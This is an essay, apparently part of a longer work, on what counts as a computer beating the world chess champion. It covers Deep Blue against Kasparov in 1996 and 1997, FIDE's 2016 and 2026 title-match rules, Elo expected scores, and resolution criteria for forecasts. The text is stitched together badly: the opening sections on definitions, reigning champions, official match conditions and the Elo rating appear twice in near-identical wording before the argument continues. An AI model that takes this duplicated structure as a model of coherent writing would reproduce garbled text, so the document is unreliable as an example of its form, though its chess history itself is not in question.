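# What counts as a computer beating the world champion

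## What it can mean to say that a computer beat the world champion

Historians and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have long used games to measure its progress, and the event they look for most often is a machine defeating a human world champion. The list of these wins begins with backgammon in 1979 and goes on to include chess, Go and drone racing. The date given for such a milestone depends on what the person recording it has decided to count, although a win looks easy to record because it comes with a named opponent, a score and a date.

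Chess is the best-known case. Writers agree on the results of the games but have given 1996, 1997 and 2006 as the year in which machines caught up. The first date is based on a single game won from a reigning champion, the second on a whole match, and the third on a comparison of ratings, with no match at all. *The Rise and Fall* (2026), a history of human and machine chess on a personal website, puts the turning point at 10 February 1996, when IBM's computer Deep Blue won the opening game of a match that Garry Kasparov went on to win. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts it in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 on a Swedish list for chess computers and Kasparov, then the highest-rated human, was rated 2851. Katja Grace, the page's primary author, knew that Deep Blue had won a match in 1997 but didn't use that date, because winning the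 match did not imply that the machine was the stronger player overall. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same Swedish list but puts the crossing in 2005, with a different program.

### Games, matches and titles

A game is one contest played to a result. A match is a series of games that two sides agree on beforehand and that is decided by total score; in chess, a win earns one point and a draw half a point. A machine can therefore win a game and lose the match, as Deep Blue did in 1996. An exhibition match is one that the players or a sponsor arrange and that no official title depends on. A title match is one that a governing body recognises as deciding who is world champion. A rematch is a later match between the same two sides, usually at the loser's request. Adrien (2024), in an essay on chess since Deep Blue, uses the word for the 1997 contest, which the machine's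 side played after losing in 1996.

The time control is the thinking time each side has for a game or for a set number of moves. The playing conditions are everything the sides agree about how they will play: the time control, the number of games, the equipment, who officiates, and whether each side may study the other's past games. Access to past games matters because a champion's games are public and go back years, while a new program may have no published games.

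The reigning champion is the person who holds the world title on the day of play. In chess this has not always been one person. According to Infostart's *18 éves az új sakkvilágbajnok* (2024), a Hungarian news report with a list of title-holders, Kasparov left the championship of FIDE, the International Chess Federation, in 1993 and defended his title under his own body, the Professional Chess Association. FIDE's title went to Anatoly Karpov, who still held it when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue therefore never played FIDE's world champion, and someone who had bet in 1995 that no computer would beat "the FIDE champion" would have had grounds for refusing to pay. The same list has Kasparov as his own association's champion until 2000, so he kept that title after losing to Deep Blue.

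The world champion is not always the strongest player. Magnus Carlsen did not play in the 2023 title match because he lacked motivation, and Ding Liren became champion by beating Ian Nepomniachtchi. Gukesh Dommaraju, who beat Ding in 2024, was ranked 26th in the world going into his first title defence in November 2026. Chess also has several world titles. Norway Chess's entry rules for a 2026 tournament reserve places for the reigning world champions (Gukesh and the women's champion, Ju Wenjun) and separate places for the leading finishers in the world championships of rapid and blitz chess, which are played at faster time controls.

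### What an official match fixes

For the match in which Gukesh defends his title, in Geneva in November and December 2026, FIDE (2026) published regulations that leave very little to the players. The opponent comes first. A challenger has to win the Candidates Tournament, in which eight players meet each other twice over 14 rounds, and FIDE set five routes into it:

- the winner of the 2024 FIDE Circuit, a ranking by results over a year of tournaments (one place);
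- the winner of the 2025 Circuit (one place);
- the top two in the 2025 Grand Swiss tournament;
- the top three in the 2025 World Cup;
- the player with the highest average rating over six months (one place).

Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan qualified for the Candidates through the World Cup, a 206-player knockout, and then won the Candidates. FIDE also set the order of substitutes if either player withdraws: the Candidates runner-up, then the third-place finisher, then the highest-rated player among those who are sufficiently active.

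None of these places is reserved for the loser of the previous title match, nor is any place in the 2028 Candidates, so a beaten champion who wants a rematch has to qualify for it like anyone else.

The match consists of 14 games, and the first player to reach 7.5 points wins. If the score is 7–7, the players play increasingly fast games to break the tie: four with 15 minutes each, two with 10 minutes, two with 3 minutes, and then single 3-minute games until somebody wins one. According to Infostart, faster games settled three of the five title matches from 2016 to 2024.

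FIDE appoints a chief arbiter and a deputy who doubles as fair-play officer, and one of the two must be in the playing area throughout. A technical delegate outranks the organisers on anything that affects equal playing conditions and also chairs the appeals committee. Players pass a security check, may not bring in a telephone or other technical equipment, and may leave the venue during a game only with an arbiter. Minor rules are enforced too. Hindustan Times' *World Chess Championship* reported that Gukesh received two extra minutes on his clock in the first game at Geneva because Sindarov wrongly claimed a draw by repetition.

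Even official conditions are not one fixed thing, as a comparison with FIDE's rules for the 2016 title match makes plain.

| | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 12 | 14 |
| Points needed to win | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Time for each player | 100 minutes for 40 moves, 50 for the next 20, 15 for the rest, plus 30 seconds a move from move 1 | 120 minutes for 40 moves, 30 for the rest, plus 30 seconds a move from move 41 |
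| No agreed draws before | Black's 30th move | Black's 40th move |
| First tie-break | four games of 25 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | four games of 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move |
| Last resort | one game, in which a draw gives Black the title | single 3-minute games until one has a winner |

Players had up to 180 minutes for their first 60 moves in 2016 and have up to 160 in 2026. The phrase "standard tournament conditions", which is common in accounts of machine victories, therefore needs to be given with a year.

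A computer has no route into this system. Under FIDE's (2023) rating rules, a player enters the official list through a national federation unless FIDE's Council approves an exception. FIDE also does not rate a match in which one side has no rating, so a champion who lost ten games in a row to an unregistered program would keep his title and his official rating. Anyone arranging a match between a chess champion and a computer has to negotiate privately everything that FIDE settles by regulation, and each term can favor one side.

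### The Elo rating

Ratings offer a way to compare players who have never met. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, inferred from results, and only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating exceeds an opponent's by d points, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where the expected score is the average number of points per game. Sindarov came to Geneva with 2782 and Gukesh with 2710, so d is 72 for Sindarov. Dividing by 400 gives 0.18; 10 to the power −0.18 is about 0.66; and 1/1.66 is about 0.60. Sindarov should average 0.60 points a game and Gukesh 0.40. An edge of 200 points, as ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* notes, corresponds to 76 per cent. FIDE itself works from a printed table, to which the formula is a close approximation according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*; for a gap of 69 to 76 points the table also has 0.60.

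An expected score differs from a probability of winning because a draw counts as half a point. Sixty points from a hundred games could mean sixty wins and forty losses, or twenty wins and eighty draws.

After an event, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), a rule that the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives in the same form. FIDE sets K at 10 for players who have reached 2400, so their ratings change slowly. FIDE estimates that a rating at that setting turns over in about 75 games. Over a 14-game title match, Sindarov's expected total is 8.4 points. If he won the match 8–6, he would become world champion but lose four rating points, because he had scored slightly less than his rating predicted.

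FIDE describes its rating scale as arbitrary, and adding 100 points to everyone on a list would not change the formula's predictions. A program's rating on a computer list can therefore be compared with a person's rating on FIDE's list only if enough games between people and programs connect the two lists.

### Three claims under one headline

"Computer beats world champion" can mean that the machine won an event, that it is stronger than the champion, or that it is stronger than every human under any fair conditions. People switch between these meanings without noticing, I suspect because the headline is the same each time.

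## What it can mean to say that a computer beat the world champion

Historians and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have long used games to measure progress, and they most often look for a machine's victory over a human world champion. The list of these victories begins with backgammon in 1979 and runs through chess and Go to drone racing. The date recorded for such a milestone depends on what the person recording it counts as a victory, even though each win has a named opponent, a score and a date.

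In chess, the best-known case, writers agree on the results but differ on whether machines caught up in 1996, 1997 or 2006. The date is 1996 if winning one game against a reigning champion is enough, 1997 if the machine has to win a match, and 2006 if ratings are compared instead. *The Rise and Fall* (2026), a history of human and machine chess on a personal website, chooses 10 February 1996, when IBM's computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match that Garry Kasparov went on to win. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) chooses 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 on a Swedish list for chess computers and Kasparov, then the highest-rated human, was rated 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same Swedish list but puts the crossing at 2005, with a different program. Katja Grace, the primary author of the AI Impacts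 page, did not use Deep Blue's 1997 match win because it did not imply that the machine was the stronger player overall.

### Games, matches and titles

A game is one contest played to a result. A match is a series of games that two sides agree on beforehand, and the total score decides it; in chess, a win earns one point and a draw half a point. A machine can therefore win a game and lose the match, as Deep Blue did in 1996. An exhibition match is one that the players or a sponsor arrange and that no official title depends on. A title match is one that a governing body recognises as deciding the world champion. A rematch is a later match between the same two sides, usually at the loser's request. Adrien (2024), in an essay on chess since Deep Blue, uses "rematch" for the 1997 contest, which the machine's side entered having lost the previous match.

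The time control is the thinking time each side has for a game or for a set number of moves. The playing conditions are everything the sides agree about how they will play, including the time control, the number of games, the equipment, who officiates, and whether each side may study the other's past games. Access to past games matters because a champion's games are public and go back years, while a new program may have no published games.

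The reigning champion is the person who holds the world title on the day of play. In chess, more than one person has sometimes held a world title at the same time. Infostart's *18 éves az új sakkvilágbajnok* (2024), a Hungarian news report with a list of title-holders, says that Kasparov broke with FIDE, the International Chess Federation, in 1993 and defended his title under his own body, the Professional Chess Association. FIDE's title went to Anatoly Karpov, who still held it in 1997. By FIDE's reckoning, Kasparov was therefore not the world champion when Deep Blue beat him that year, and someone who had bet in 1995 that no computer would beat "the FIDE champion" would have had grounds for refusing to pay. The same list shows Kasparov as his own association's champion until 2000, so he kept that title after losing to Deep Blue.

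The champion is not always the strongest player, either. Magnus Carlsen stayed out of the 2023 title match because he lacked motivation, and Ding Liren became champion by beating Ian Nepomniachtchi. Gukesh Dommaraju, who beat Ding in 2024, was ranked 26th in the world going into his first title defence in November 2026. There are also several world titles. The entry rules for a 2026 Norway Chess tournament reserve places for the reigning world champions (Gukesh and the women's champion, Ju Wenjun) and separate places for the leading finishers in the world championships of rapid and blitz chess, which give players less time.

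### What an official match fixes

For Gukesh's defence, in Geneva in November and December 2026, FIDE (2026) published regulations that leave very little to the players. A challenger has to win the Candidates Tournament, in which eight players meet each other twice over 14 rounds, and FIDE set five routes into it:

- the winner of the 2024 FIDE Circuit, a ranking by results over a year of tournaments (one place);
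- the winner of the 2025 Circuit (one place);
- the top two in the 2025 Grand Swiss tournament;
- the top three in the 2025 World Cup;
- the player with the highest average rating over six months (one place).

Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan qualified for the Candidates through the World Cup, a knockout that had 206 players by FIDE's count, and then won the Candidates. If either finalist withdraws, FIDE will replace him with the Candidates runner-up, then the third-place finisher, then the highest-rated player who has been sufficiently active.

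None of the eight places is reserved for the loser of the previous title match, and FIDE has not reserved one for the loser in the 2028 Candidates either. A beaten champion who wants a rematch has to qualify like anyone else.

The match consists of 14 games, and the first player to reach 7.5 points wins. If the score is tied at 7–7, the players play increasingly fast games: four with 15 minutes each, two with 10 minutes, two with 3 minutes, and then single 3-minute games until somebody wins one. According to Infostart, faster games settled three of the five title matches from 2016 to 2024.

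FIDE appoints a chief arbiter and a deputy who is also the fair-play officer, and one of the two must be in the playing area throughout. A technical delegate outranks the organisers on anything affecting equal playing conditions and chairs the appeals committee. Players pass a security check, may not bring in a telephone or other extraneous equipment, and may leave the venue during a game only with an arbiter. Smaller rules also affect play. Hindustan Times' *World Chess Championship* reported that in the first game at Geneva, Gukesh received two extra minutes on his clock after Sindarov wrongly claimed a draw by repetition.

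Official conditions also change from one match to the next. FIDE's rules for the 2016 title match differ from the current ones on nearly every point:

| | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 12 | 14 |
| Points needed to win | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Time for each player | 100 minutes for 40 moves, 50 for the next 20, 15 for the rest, plus 30 seconds a move from move 1 | 120 minutes for 40 moves, 30 for the rest, plus 30 seconds a move from move 41 |
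| No agreed draws before | Black's 30th move | Black's 40th move |
| First tie-break | four games of 25 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | four games of 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move |
| Last resort | one game, in which a draw gives Black the title | single 3-minute games until one has a winner |

*The Rise and Fall* says that Deep Blue's 1996 win came under "standard tournament conditions". That phrase needs a year, because the time limits change. A player had up to 180 minutes for the first 60 moves under the 2016 rules and has up to 160 under the 2026 rules.

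A computer has no route into this system. Under the rating rules of FIDE (2023), a player enters the official list through a national federation unless FIDE's Council approves an exception. FIDE also does not rate a match in which one side has no rating, so a champion who lost ten games in a row to an unregistered program would keep his title and official rating. Anyone who wants to arrange a match between a chess champion and a computer has to negotiate privately all the terms that FIDE normally sets by regulation, and each term can favor one side.

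### The Elo rating

Ratings offer a way to compare players who have never met. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength that a federation works out from results, and only the differences between ratings carry meaning. If a player's rating exceeds an opponent's by d points, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where the expected score is the average number of points per game. Sindarov came to Geneva with 2782 and Gukesh with 2710, so d is 72 for Sindarov. Dividing by 400 gives 0.18; 10 to the power −0.18 is about 0.66; and 1/1.66 is about 0.60. Sindarov should average 0.60 points a game and Gukesh 0.40. An edge of 200 points, as ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* notes, corresponds to 76 per cent. FIDE itself works from a printed table, and the formula is only a close approximation to it, according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*. For a gap of 69 to 76 points the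 table also has 0.60.

An expected score is not a probability of winning. Sixty points from a hundred games could mean sixty wins and forty losses, or twenty wins and eighty draws.

After an event, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives the same rule. FIDE sets K at 10 for players who have reached 2400, so their ratings change slowly, and it estimates that such a rating turns over in about 75 games. In a 14-game title match, Sindarov's expected total is 8.4 points. If he won 8–6, he would become world champion but lose four rating points, because he had scored slightly less than the ratings predicted.

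FIDE describes its rating scale as arbitrary, and adding 100 points to everyone on a list would change none of the formula's predictions. A program's rating on a computer list can therefore be compared with a person's rating on FIDE's list only if enough games between people and programs link the two lists.

### Three claims under one headline

"Computer beats world champion" can mean that the machine won an event, that it is stronger than the champion, or that it is stronger than every human under any fair conditions.

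The claim that a computer won an event needs the least evidence, only the score and a record of the conditions. It concerns one occasion and stays true whatever happens afterwards. But whether the computer beat the world champion can depend on who formally held the title that day. On 3 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Gukesh Dommaraju short of winning ways at World Chess Championship*, Sindarov led Gukesh 5–3 after eight games. Gukesh was still the reigning champion that evening, so a program would have had to beat him rather than Sindarov, even though Sindarov had the higher rating and was winning the match.

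Calling a machine stronger than the champion means that it would score more than half the points over a long run of games, under stated conditions. A short match is weak evidence of this. If no games were drawn, a player with an expected score of 0.40, like Gukesh against Sindarov, would win a six-game match about 18 per cent of the time and tie another 28 per cent. Draws lower the 18 per cent somewhat, but not enough to make six games decisive between opponents this close. Better evidence would be a long series against the same version of the program, or a rating on a list that includes both people and machines.

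A different claim is that the computer is stronger than every human under any fair conditions, which a single counterexample would refute. This claim covers players other than the champion, slow and fast games, and opponents who have had months to study the program for weaknesses. No single match tests all of that. In chess, the evidence is mostly the size of the rating gap. AI Impacts gives a rating of 3558 for the best program in July 2020 and 2882 for the highest human rating on record, Carlsen's in 2014. Taken at face value, a gap of 676 points means an expected score of 0.98 for the program, or about four draws and no wins for the human in a hundred games. The two ratings come from separate lists, so the 0.98 is not exact, but the program would still be far ahead if matching the lists introduced an error of 100 or 200 points.

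None of these claims implies the next. A machine can win a match by luck, and it can be stronger than a champion ranked 26th but lose to the top-ranked player. It can also be stronger than everyone without having played a champion.

This is why a forecaster has to choose which meaning to use before the event. Suppose somebody predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the world chess champion before 2000. The prediction came true if judged by a game or a match, but failed by several years if judged by the Swedish ratings. If it meant beating every human under any fair conditions, nobody in 2000 had the evidence to settle it. Written conditions called resolution criteria decide how a bet or a forecasting question ends. If they are vague, the judge has to choose a meaning afterwards, knowing which answer each choice will produce. Useful criteria would cover who counts as champion if the title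 splits or its holder declines to play, how many games the sides must play and at what time control, and whether a rating can stand in for a match. The last item is easy to overlook, but once a machine is plainly stronger, the champion has little reason to accept a challenge. A question that requires a match may then stay open, or resolve "no", long after the machine has passed every human player.

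## Deep Blue against Kasparov in 1996 and 1997

Garry Kasparov played three matches against machines built by the same small group of engineers: two fast games in 1989, six slow games in February 1996 and six more in May 1997. He won the first two matches and lost the third.

### From 1989 to the first game in Philadelphia

The group's leading designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, began building chess machines as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* reports that his machine Deep Thought tied for second in a field of over 20 masters in May 1988 and surprised observers by beating Igor Ivanov, a strong international master. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a company history page, credits Deep Thought with the first win by a program over a grandmaster, the highest title in chess apart from world champion. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) write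 that Kasparov answered "No way" when somebody at a press conference in Paris in January 1988 asked him whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. A computer had done so before their article appeared.

Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in a match of two fast games in 1989. Even a loss would have shown only that a computer could beat him at fast chess. Chabris, in *The Last Human Champion?*, mentions that he lost "speed chess" games to other programs in 1994. Anyone who counts games at any speed should therefore date the first defeat of a reigning champion to 1994 at the latest and credit it to a program other than Deep Blue. The usual lists presumably omit these games because people miscalculate more often when hurried, which gives the machine an advantage.

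IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989, and the company's next machine became Deep Blue. Hsu (1995), in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC*, told an internet newsgroup that IBM had accepted an invitation from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, to play Kasparov. The ACM wanted six games "at regular time control" in Philadelphia as part of its fiftieth-anniversary celebrations. *Rules*, a page from IBM's website for the match, gives the prize fund as $500,000, with 80 per cent for the winner. The sides would play all six games whatever the score, and a 3–3 result would be a draw, with the money shared equally. The match had no tie-break like those FIDE uses to decide title matches.

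Deep Blue won the first game on 10 February 1996. The computer scientists Jonathan Schaeffer and Aske Plaat, who reported on the matches for other builders of game-playing programs, write in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) that Kasparov stumbled in an unbalanced position. They add that no world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions before. Kasparov won the second game, drew the third and fourth, and won the last two, winning the match 4–2. He later described the first game as a wake-up call, and used the rest of the week to find weaknesses in the program's play. Most observers thought he would have increased his lead if the match had continued.

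Some reference works nonetheless date Deep Blue's victory to that opening game. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* gives the date as February 10, 1996, although Kasparov won the match a week later. IBM's history page describes the 1996 win as the first by a computer over a reigning champion under regular time controls, and the 1997 win as the first such victory in a match. Further down, the page repeats the 1997 claim without the words "in a match", but without them the claim describes what Deep Blue had already done in 1996. A lecture biography of Hsu in Stanford's *Computer Systems Laboratory Colloquium* distinguishes the two, crediting Deep Blue with the first "regulation game" in 1996 and the first "regulation match" in 1997.

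### The six games of May 1997

According to *IBM Challenge Rematch*, a page on a chess history website, Kasparov offered a rematch after winning the 1996 match, and IBM accepted. IBM had good commercial reasons to accept. Schaeffer and Plaat report that the company valued its free publicity from that match at over $250 million. The prize fund rose to $1.1 million for the rematch, with $700,000 going to the winner.

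The machine that Kasparov met in New York differed a good deal from the one he had beaten. IBM put its speed at roughly 200 million positions a second, about double the 1996 figure. Its engineers had rebuilt the special chess chips, and the machine now used 512 of them. Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, had worked on it full-time since August 1996. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu describes how Benjamin played the machine daily and took back his own moves until he found one that exposed a weakness. To correct each weakness, the engineers added chess knowledge to the evaluation function, the part of the program that scores each position. The function ended up with something like 3,000 terms. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, toured the country and played exhibition games, but the team prepared the full machine in secret.

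Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. His rating had just reached 2820, a personal record. By the Elo formula, a player should score four out of six against an opponent rated 120 points lower, so these experts were in effect rating Deep Blue at 2700 or below. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* records the games as follows.

| Game | Date | White | Moves | Result | Score (Kasparov–Deep Blue) |
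|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May | Kasparov | 45 | Kasparov won | 1–0 |
| 2 | 4 May | Deep Blue | 45 | Deep Blue won | 1–1 |
| 3 | 6 May | Kasparov | 48 | Draw | 1½–1½ |
| 4 | 7 May | Deep Blue | 56 | Draw | 2–2 |
| 5 | 10 May | Kasparov | 49 | Draw | 2½–2½ |
| 6 | 11 May | Deep Blue | 19 | Deep Blue won | 2½–3½ |

In game 1, Kasparov gave up material for a lasting positional advantage, a trade that computers of the time tended to misjudge. He won, and nearly everyone went back to predicting that he would win the match easily. Later analysis showed that Deep Blue could have drawn after the queens came off the board.

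Kasparov again chose a slow opening with blocked pawns in game 2, but this time the machine outplayed him. Schaeffer and Plaat thought few people shown the moves would have guessed that White was a computer. Kasparov resigned after White's 45th move. Chess players on the internet soon found he could have saved the game by perpetual check, an endless series of checks from which the other king cannot escape. His helpers waited until lunch the next day to tell him, and he thought for five minutes before agreeing that he had missed it. Schaeffer and Plaat state that the position was a draw, whereas the Chessprogramming wiki calls it "possibly drawn".

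A resignation ends a game whatever the position, so game 2 counts as a Deep Blue win in every record. If Kasparov had played on and drawn, and the other five results had stayed the same, the match would have finished 3–3. But those results might well have changed. Kasparov wrote in *Time* magazine two weeks later that game 2 had left a scar and kept him from concentrating as usual in later games.

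Kasparov had chances to win all three drawn games. In game 3 he built up a strong position and then gave up a pawn for too little. In game 4, short of time, he missed at least one win. Game 5 followed two days of rest, and several grandmasters expected him to win it, but Deep Blue forced a draw by perpetual check.

Game 6 lasted less than an hour. Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann Defence, an opening he rarely played against people, and on his seventh move he pushed a pawn to attack Deep Blue's knight. Deep Blue gave up the knight for a pawn two squares in front of his king, and Kasparov never got his pieces out. Schaeffer and Plaat think he mixed up the order of two standard moves. Kasparov told a ChessBase reporter in 2018, in remarks reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, that he knew the sacrifice was strong but was counting on the machine to retreat, because computers did not give up a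 piece without a concrete gain in sight.

Hsu's recollection fits that explanation better than it fits a slip. He called the move a gamble and said that, shortly before the match, somebody had described beating a computer from the same position. Afterwards an international master tried it against the commercial programs and beat them all. Hsu believed that even the 1996 version of Deep Blue would have lost with White. But his team had looked at the position about two months before the match and found that the new machine rated attacking the king highly enough to continue the attack. If he and Kasparov are right, Kasparov lost the deciding game because he guessed wrong about his opponent, and he might have avoided the mistake if he had seen recent games by the new machine.

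### The match rules

The ACM and IBM agreed with Kasparov on 20 clauses of playing conditions, which Yergin (2005) copied in full in *Re*, a post on a computer-chess forum. A forum copy is a weak source by itself, but two other documents support it. IBM's page for the 1996 match has most of the same clauses in similar words, and *Match Rules*, from an Othello match between world champion Murakami and the program Logistello, follows the opening clauses almost phrase for phrase.

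Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves, one hour for the next 20 and 30 minutes for the rest. The total of 180 minutes for the first 60 moves is the same as in FIDE's 2016 title match, so "regular time control" is a fair description. Kasparov could choose the chess clock, and he drew lots for the colors in the first game.

The ACM appointed the arbiter, who had to be acceptable to both IBM and Kasparov. If either side disputed a decision, an ACM appeals board made the final ruling, and both sides had to approve its members too. The board also had to monitor the playing hall and the other rooms the two sides used. Comeau reports in *On the scene with Deep Blue II* that Monty Newborn, a McGill University computer scientist who had organized the 1996 match, was responsible for the umpires and the board.

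Deep Blue itself stayed at an IBM research centre outside the city. An IBM operator sat opposite Kasparov, typed in his moves and played the machine's replies on the board. The operator's powers went further than that:

- IBM could change operators during a game, as long as it was not Kasparov's turn to move.
- If the machine had a technical problem, the operator could talk to anyone he chose.
- If the program failed, for instance by refusing a legal move, the operator could set up the position in it again.
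- He could tell the machine at any time during its turn how much time was left, whereas in 1996 the program had to ask first.
- He could offer a draw, accept one or resign, with or without consulting Deep Blue.

Deep Blue's clock kept running during most faults. If the operator relayed a move wrongly, the arbiter would restore the position from before the mistake and give Kasparov five extra minutes.

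The last power on the list let people make one kind of chess decision for the machine. In the fifth game in 1996, for example, Deep Blue's team declined Kasparov's draw offer, and the machine then lost.

Rule 13 has attracted more suspicion. It let IBM replace any or all of the hardware and software "at any time during play". IBM could do this work only when it was not Kasparov's turn, and work inside the playing hall also had to be absolutely necessary. Work in the control room, where IBM's staff had a second terminal, did not have to be necessary. Read literally, the rule let IBM install a different program in the middle of a game for any reason, as long as it did so while its own clock was running. Yergin called the rule "quite revealing", but IBM had published nearly the same rule in 1996, without any requirement of necessity, and Kasparov won that year's match under it.

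Changing the program between games is comparable to what human players do between games. Kasparov had helpers in New York, among them the grandmaster Yuri Dokhoian, and any champion goes over a lost game with his team before the next one. But a player can do nothing equivalent to changing the software during a game. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, describes the format of both matches as a machine and humans against one human. Allowing Deep Blue's makers to alter the program each night also affects what the score measures, because the six games were not strictly against one opponent.

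### Four objections and the replies to them

Kasparov set out several complaints in *Time* on 26 May 1997, which Schaeffer and Plaat quote at length. He objected first that IBM, his opponent and also the sponsor, controlled the site and the conditions. Schaeffer and Plaat concede that he had a point, since IBM was paying everyone who was supposed to be impartial. They add that they do not doubt the officials' integrity, and that the arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. Their reply greatly weakens his claim to have been treated unfairly, as does his own statement that he had accepted the conditions and that this was his fault. The reply is a weaker answer to the conflict of interest itself, which existed in both years and does not arise in a FIDE title match, where neither player pays the arbiter.

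He also complained that IBM would not give him printouts of the machine's calculations, and he still lacked the complete set two weeks after the match. Kasparov had a precedent for expecting them, because the 1996 rules required the operator to give the arbiter "a computer printout of the game" within an hour of its end. None of the 20 clauses for 1997 mentions a printout, so IBM broke no rule on that list by holding them back, though the contract may have gone into more detail. When Kasparov played another program, Deep Junior, in 2003, the operator had to hand its log file to the arbiter immediately after each game, according to ChessBase's *Man vs Computer*, and Kasparov was to receive the latest version of the program six months in advance.

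The printouts mattered because Kasparov had made a more serious accusation after game 3, that a person had chosen some of Deep Blue's moves in game 2. On its 37th move in that game, Deep Blue could have brought its queen in to win material. It moved a bishop instead, which left Kasparov with no active play. He thought only the best players in the world could find such a move, and he could not understand how a machine that found it had then allowed an "easy" draw a few moves later.

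Schaeffer and Plaat explain both moves by how far ahead the program searched. Deep Blue's first choice was the queen move, but its score dropped as the program searched deeper, because Kasparov would get active play in return for the material. The program searched for about 15 minutes instead of its usual three, and found that the bishop move kept the gains without giving him that play. All of this was within its search horizon, the number of moves ahead that it could examine, but the perpetual check at the end of the game was just beyond it. They point out that Kasparov missed the same draw, so it cannot have been very easy to find.

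This account convincingly explains how a machine could have played both moves, and it fits the combination at least as well as a hidden grandmaster does. Hsu gives a further reason why the play looked human: Benjamin had taught the team to reward the machine for lining up its pieces behind a file it had not yet opened, and Deep Blue did so in game 2. The rules allowed people to shape the machine's chess in this way long before the game, but Kasparov alleged that it had help during the game. Schaeffer and Plaat call his accusations unsubstantiated, and the case for them consists almost entirely of his surprise. Still, a log given to the arbiter that evening would have shown whether the score of the queen move fell. Kasparov had reason to want the log then, because IBM would have had time to alter it later. A log of game 2 seems to have been circulating by June 2003, since the Chessprogramming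 wiki lists a forum post about one.

Schaeffer and Plaat raise the last objection themselves. IBM, they write, "bought the right to play Kasparov; they did not earn it". A human challenger would have had to come through the Candidates matches against other leading grandmasters. Schaeffer had reason to notice this, because his checkers program, Chinook, had qualified for a title match by playing. Chess programs had no such route, so it is hard to blame IBM. But the result is still limited evidence, because Deep Blue had played only one leading grandmaster under match conditions, and he might have been an unusually good or bad opponent for it.

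Schaeffer and Plaat name Anatoly Karpov as a player whose positional style might have given the machine trouble. Karpov was FIDE's world champion, so a challenger who qualified through FIDE would have played him. But Schaeffer and Plaat call Kasparov "the World Chess Champion" without qualification, as does IBM. Kasparov's own title was not at stake in New York, so the match was an exhibition.

### A milestone, but not a proof

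Schaeffer and Plaat had followed computer chess for years and congratulated Hsu and Campbell warmly. They called the result a milestone in computing history and wrote that the team had won the "holy grail of computer chess". In the same pages they asked whether one computer was now better than the best human player, and answered, "No, at least not yet." They saw no contradiction, since calling an event a milestone is not a judgement about playing strength.

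They based the "no" on the untested opponents and on their belief that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. The second reason seems weaker than it looks, because converting an advantage is part of playing chess well. A player who regularly gets good positions but fails to win them is not obviously the stronger one, and by their own account Deep Blue defended well in game 4 and amazed onlookers with its defence in game 5. Their report that Kasparov prepared poorly is a stronger argument, because with better preparation he might have scored differently against the same machine. He had refused to believe that Deep Blue could play much better than commercial programs, and he picked openings he seldom used.

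The 1997 score is weak evidence about which player was stronger. Deep Blue's 3½ points out of six correspond to an edge of only about 60 rating points, and six games are far too few to establish an edge that small. Adding the 1996 match puts Kasparov ahead by 6½ to 5½ over twelve games, but that total is also of doubtful value because the machine changed so much between the matches.

In *Deep Blue*, the team's own technical paper, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the result only as the machine's defeat of the reigning champion in a six-game match in 1997.

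### The rematch that nobody played

Kasparov wrote in *Time* that IBM "owes me, and all mankind, a re-match", and he listed his terms:

- ten games over 20 days, with a game every second day;
- the logs of ten Deep Blue games, which the machine would play beforehand against a neutral player or another computer while his representative watched;
- a date in the autumn, after he had had the summer to rest and prepare;
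- all the prize money to the winner;
- an organizer independent of IBM.

In a version reproduced in *deep blue* (2005), a blog post, Kasparov predicts that he will win 6–4. He asks for ten practice games between Deep Blue and a grandmaster, and for an independent panel to supervise both the match and the machine. Most of these terms address something that had gone wrong for him in May. He could have learned from the ten logs what kind of opponent he faced, and the panel would have dealt with the suspicion that humans had helped the machine. He doesn't ask IBM in either version to leave the machine unchanged between the practice games and the match, so he might still have met a program different from the one he had studied.

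IBM declined, and Deep Blue never competed again. The company's history page mentions that the machine went to the Smithsonian in Washington but not the challenge or why IBM refused it. IBM had commercial reasons to refuse. It estimated its free publicity from the 1997 match at $500 million, and its share price rose by more than $10. A second win would have been less newsworthy, and a loss would have detracted from the first win. In his 2005 interview with the Computer History Museum, Hsu called the result "a done deal" and said that a new match had become less likely because it would interest journalists less.

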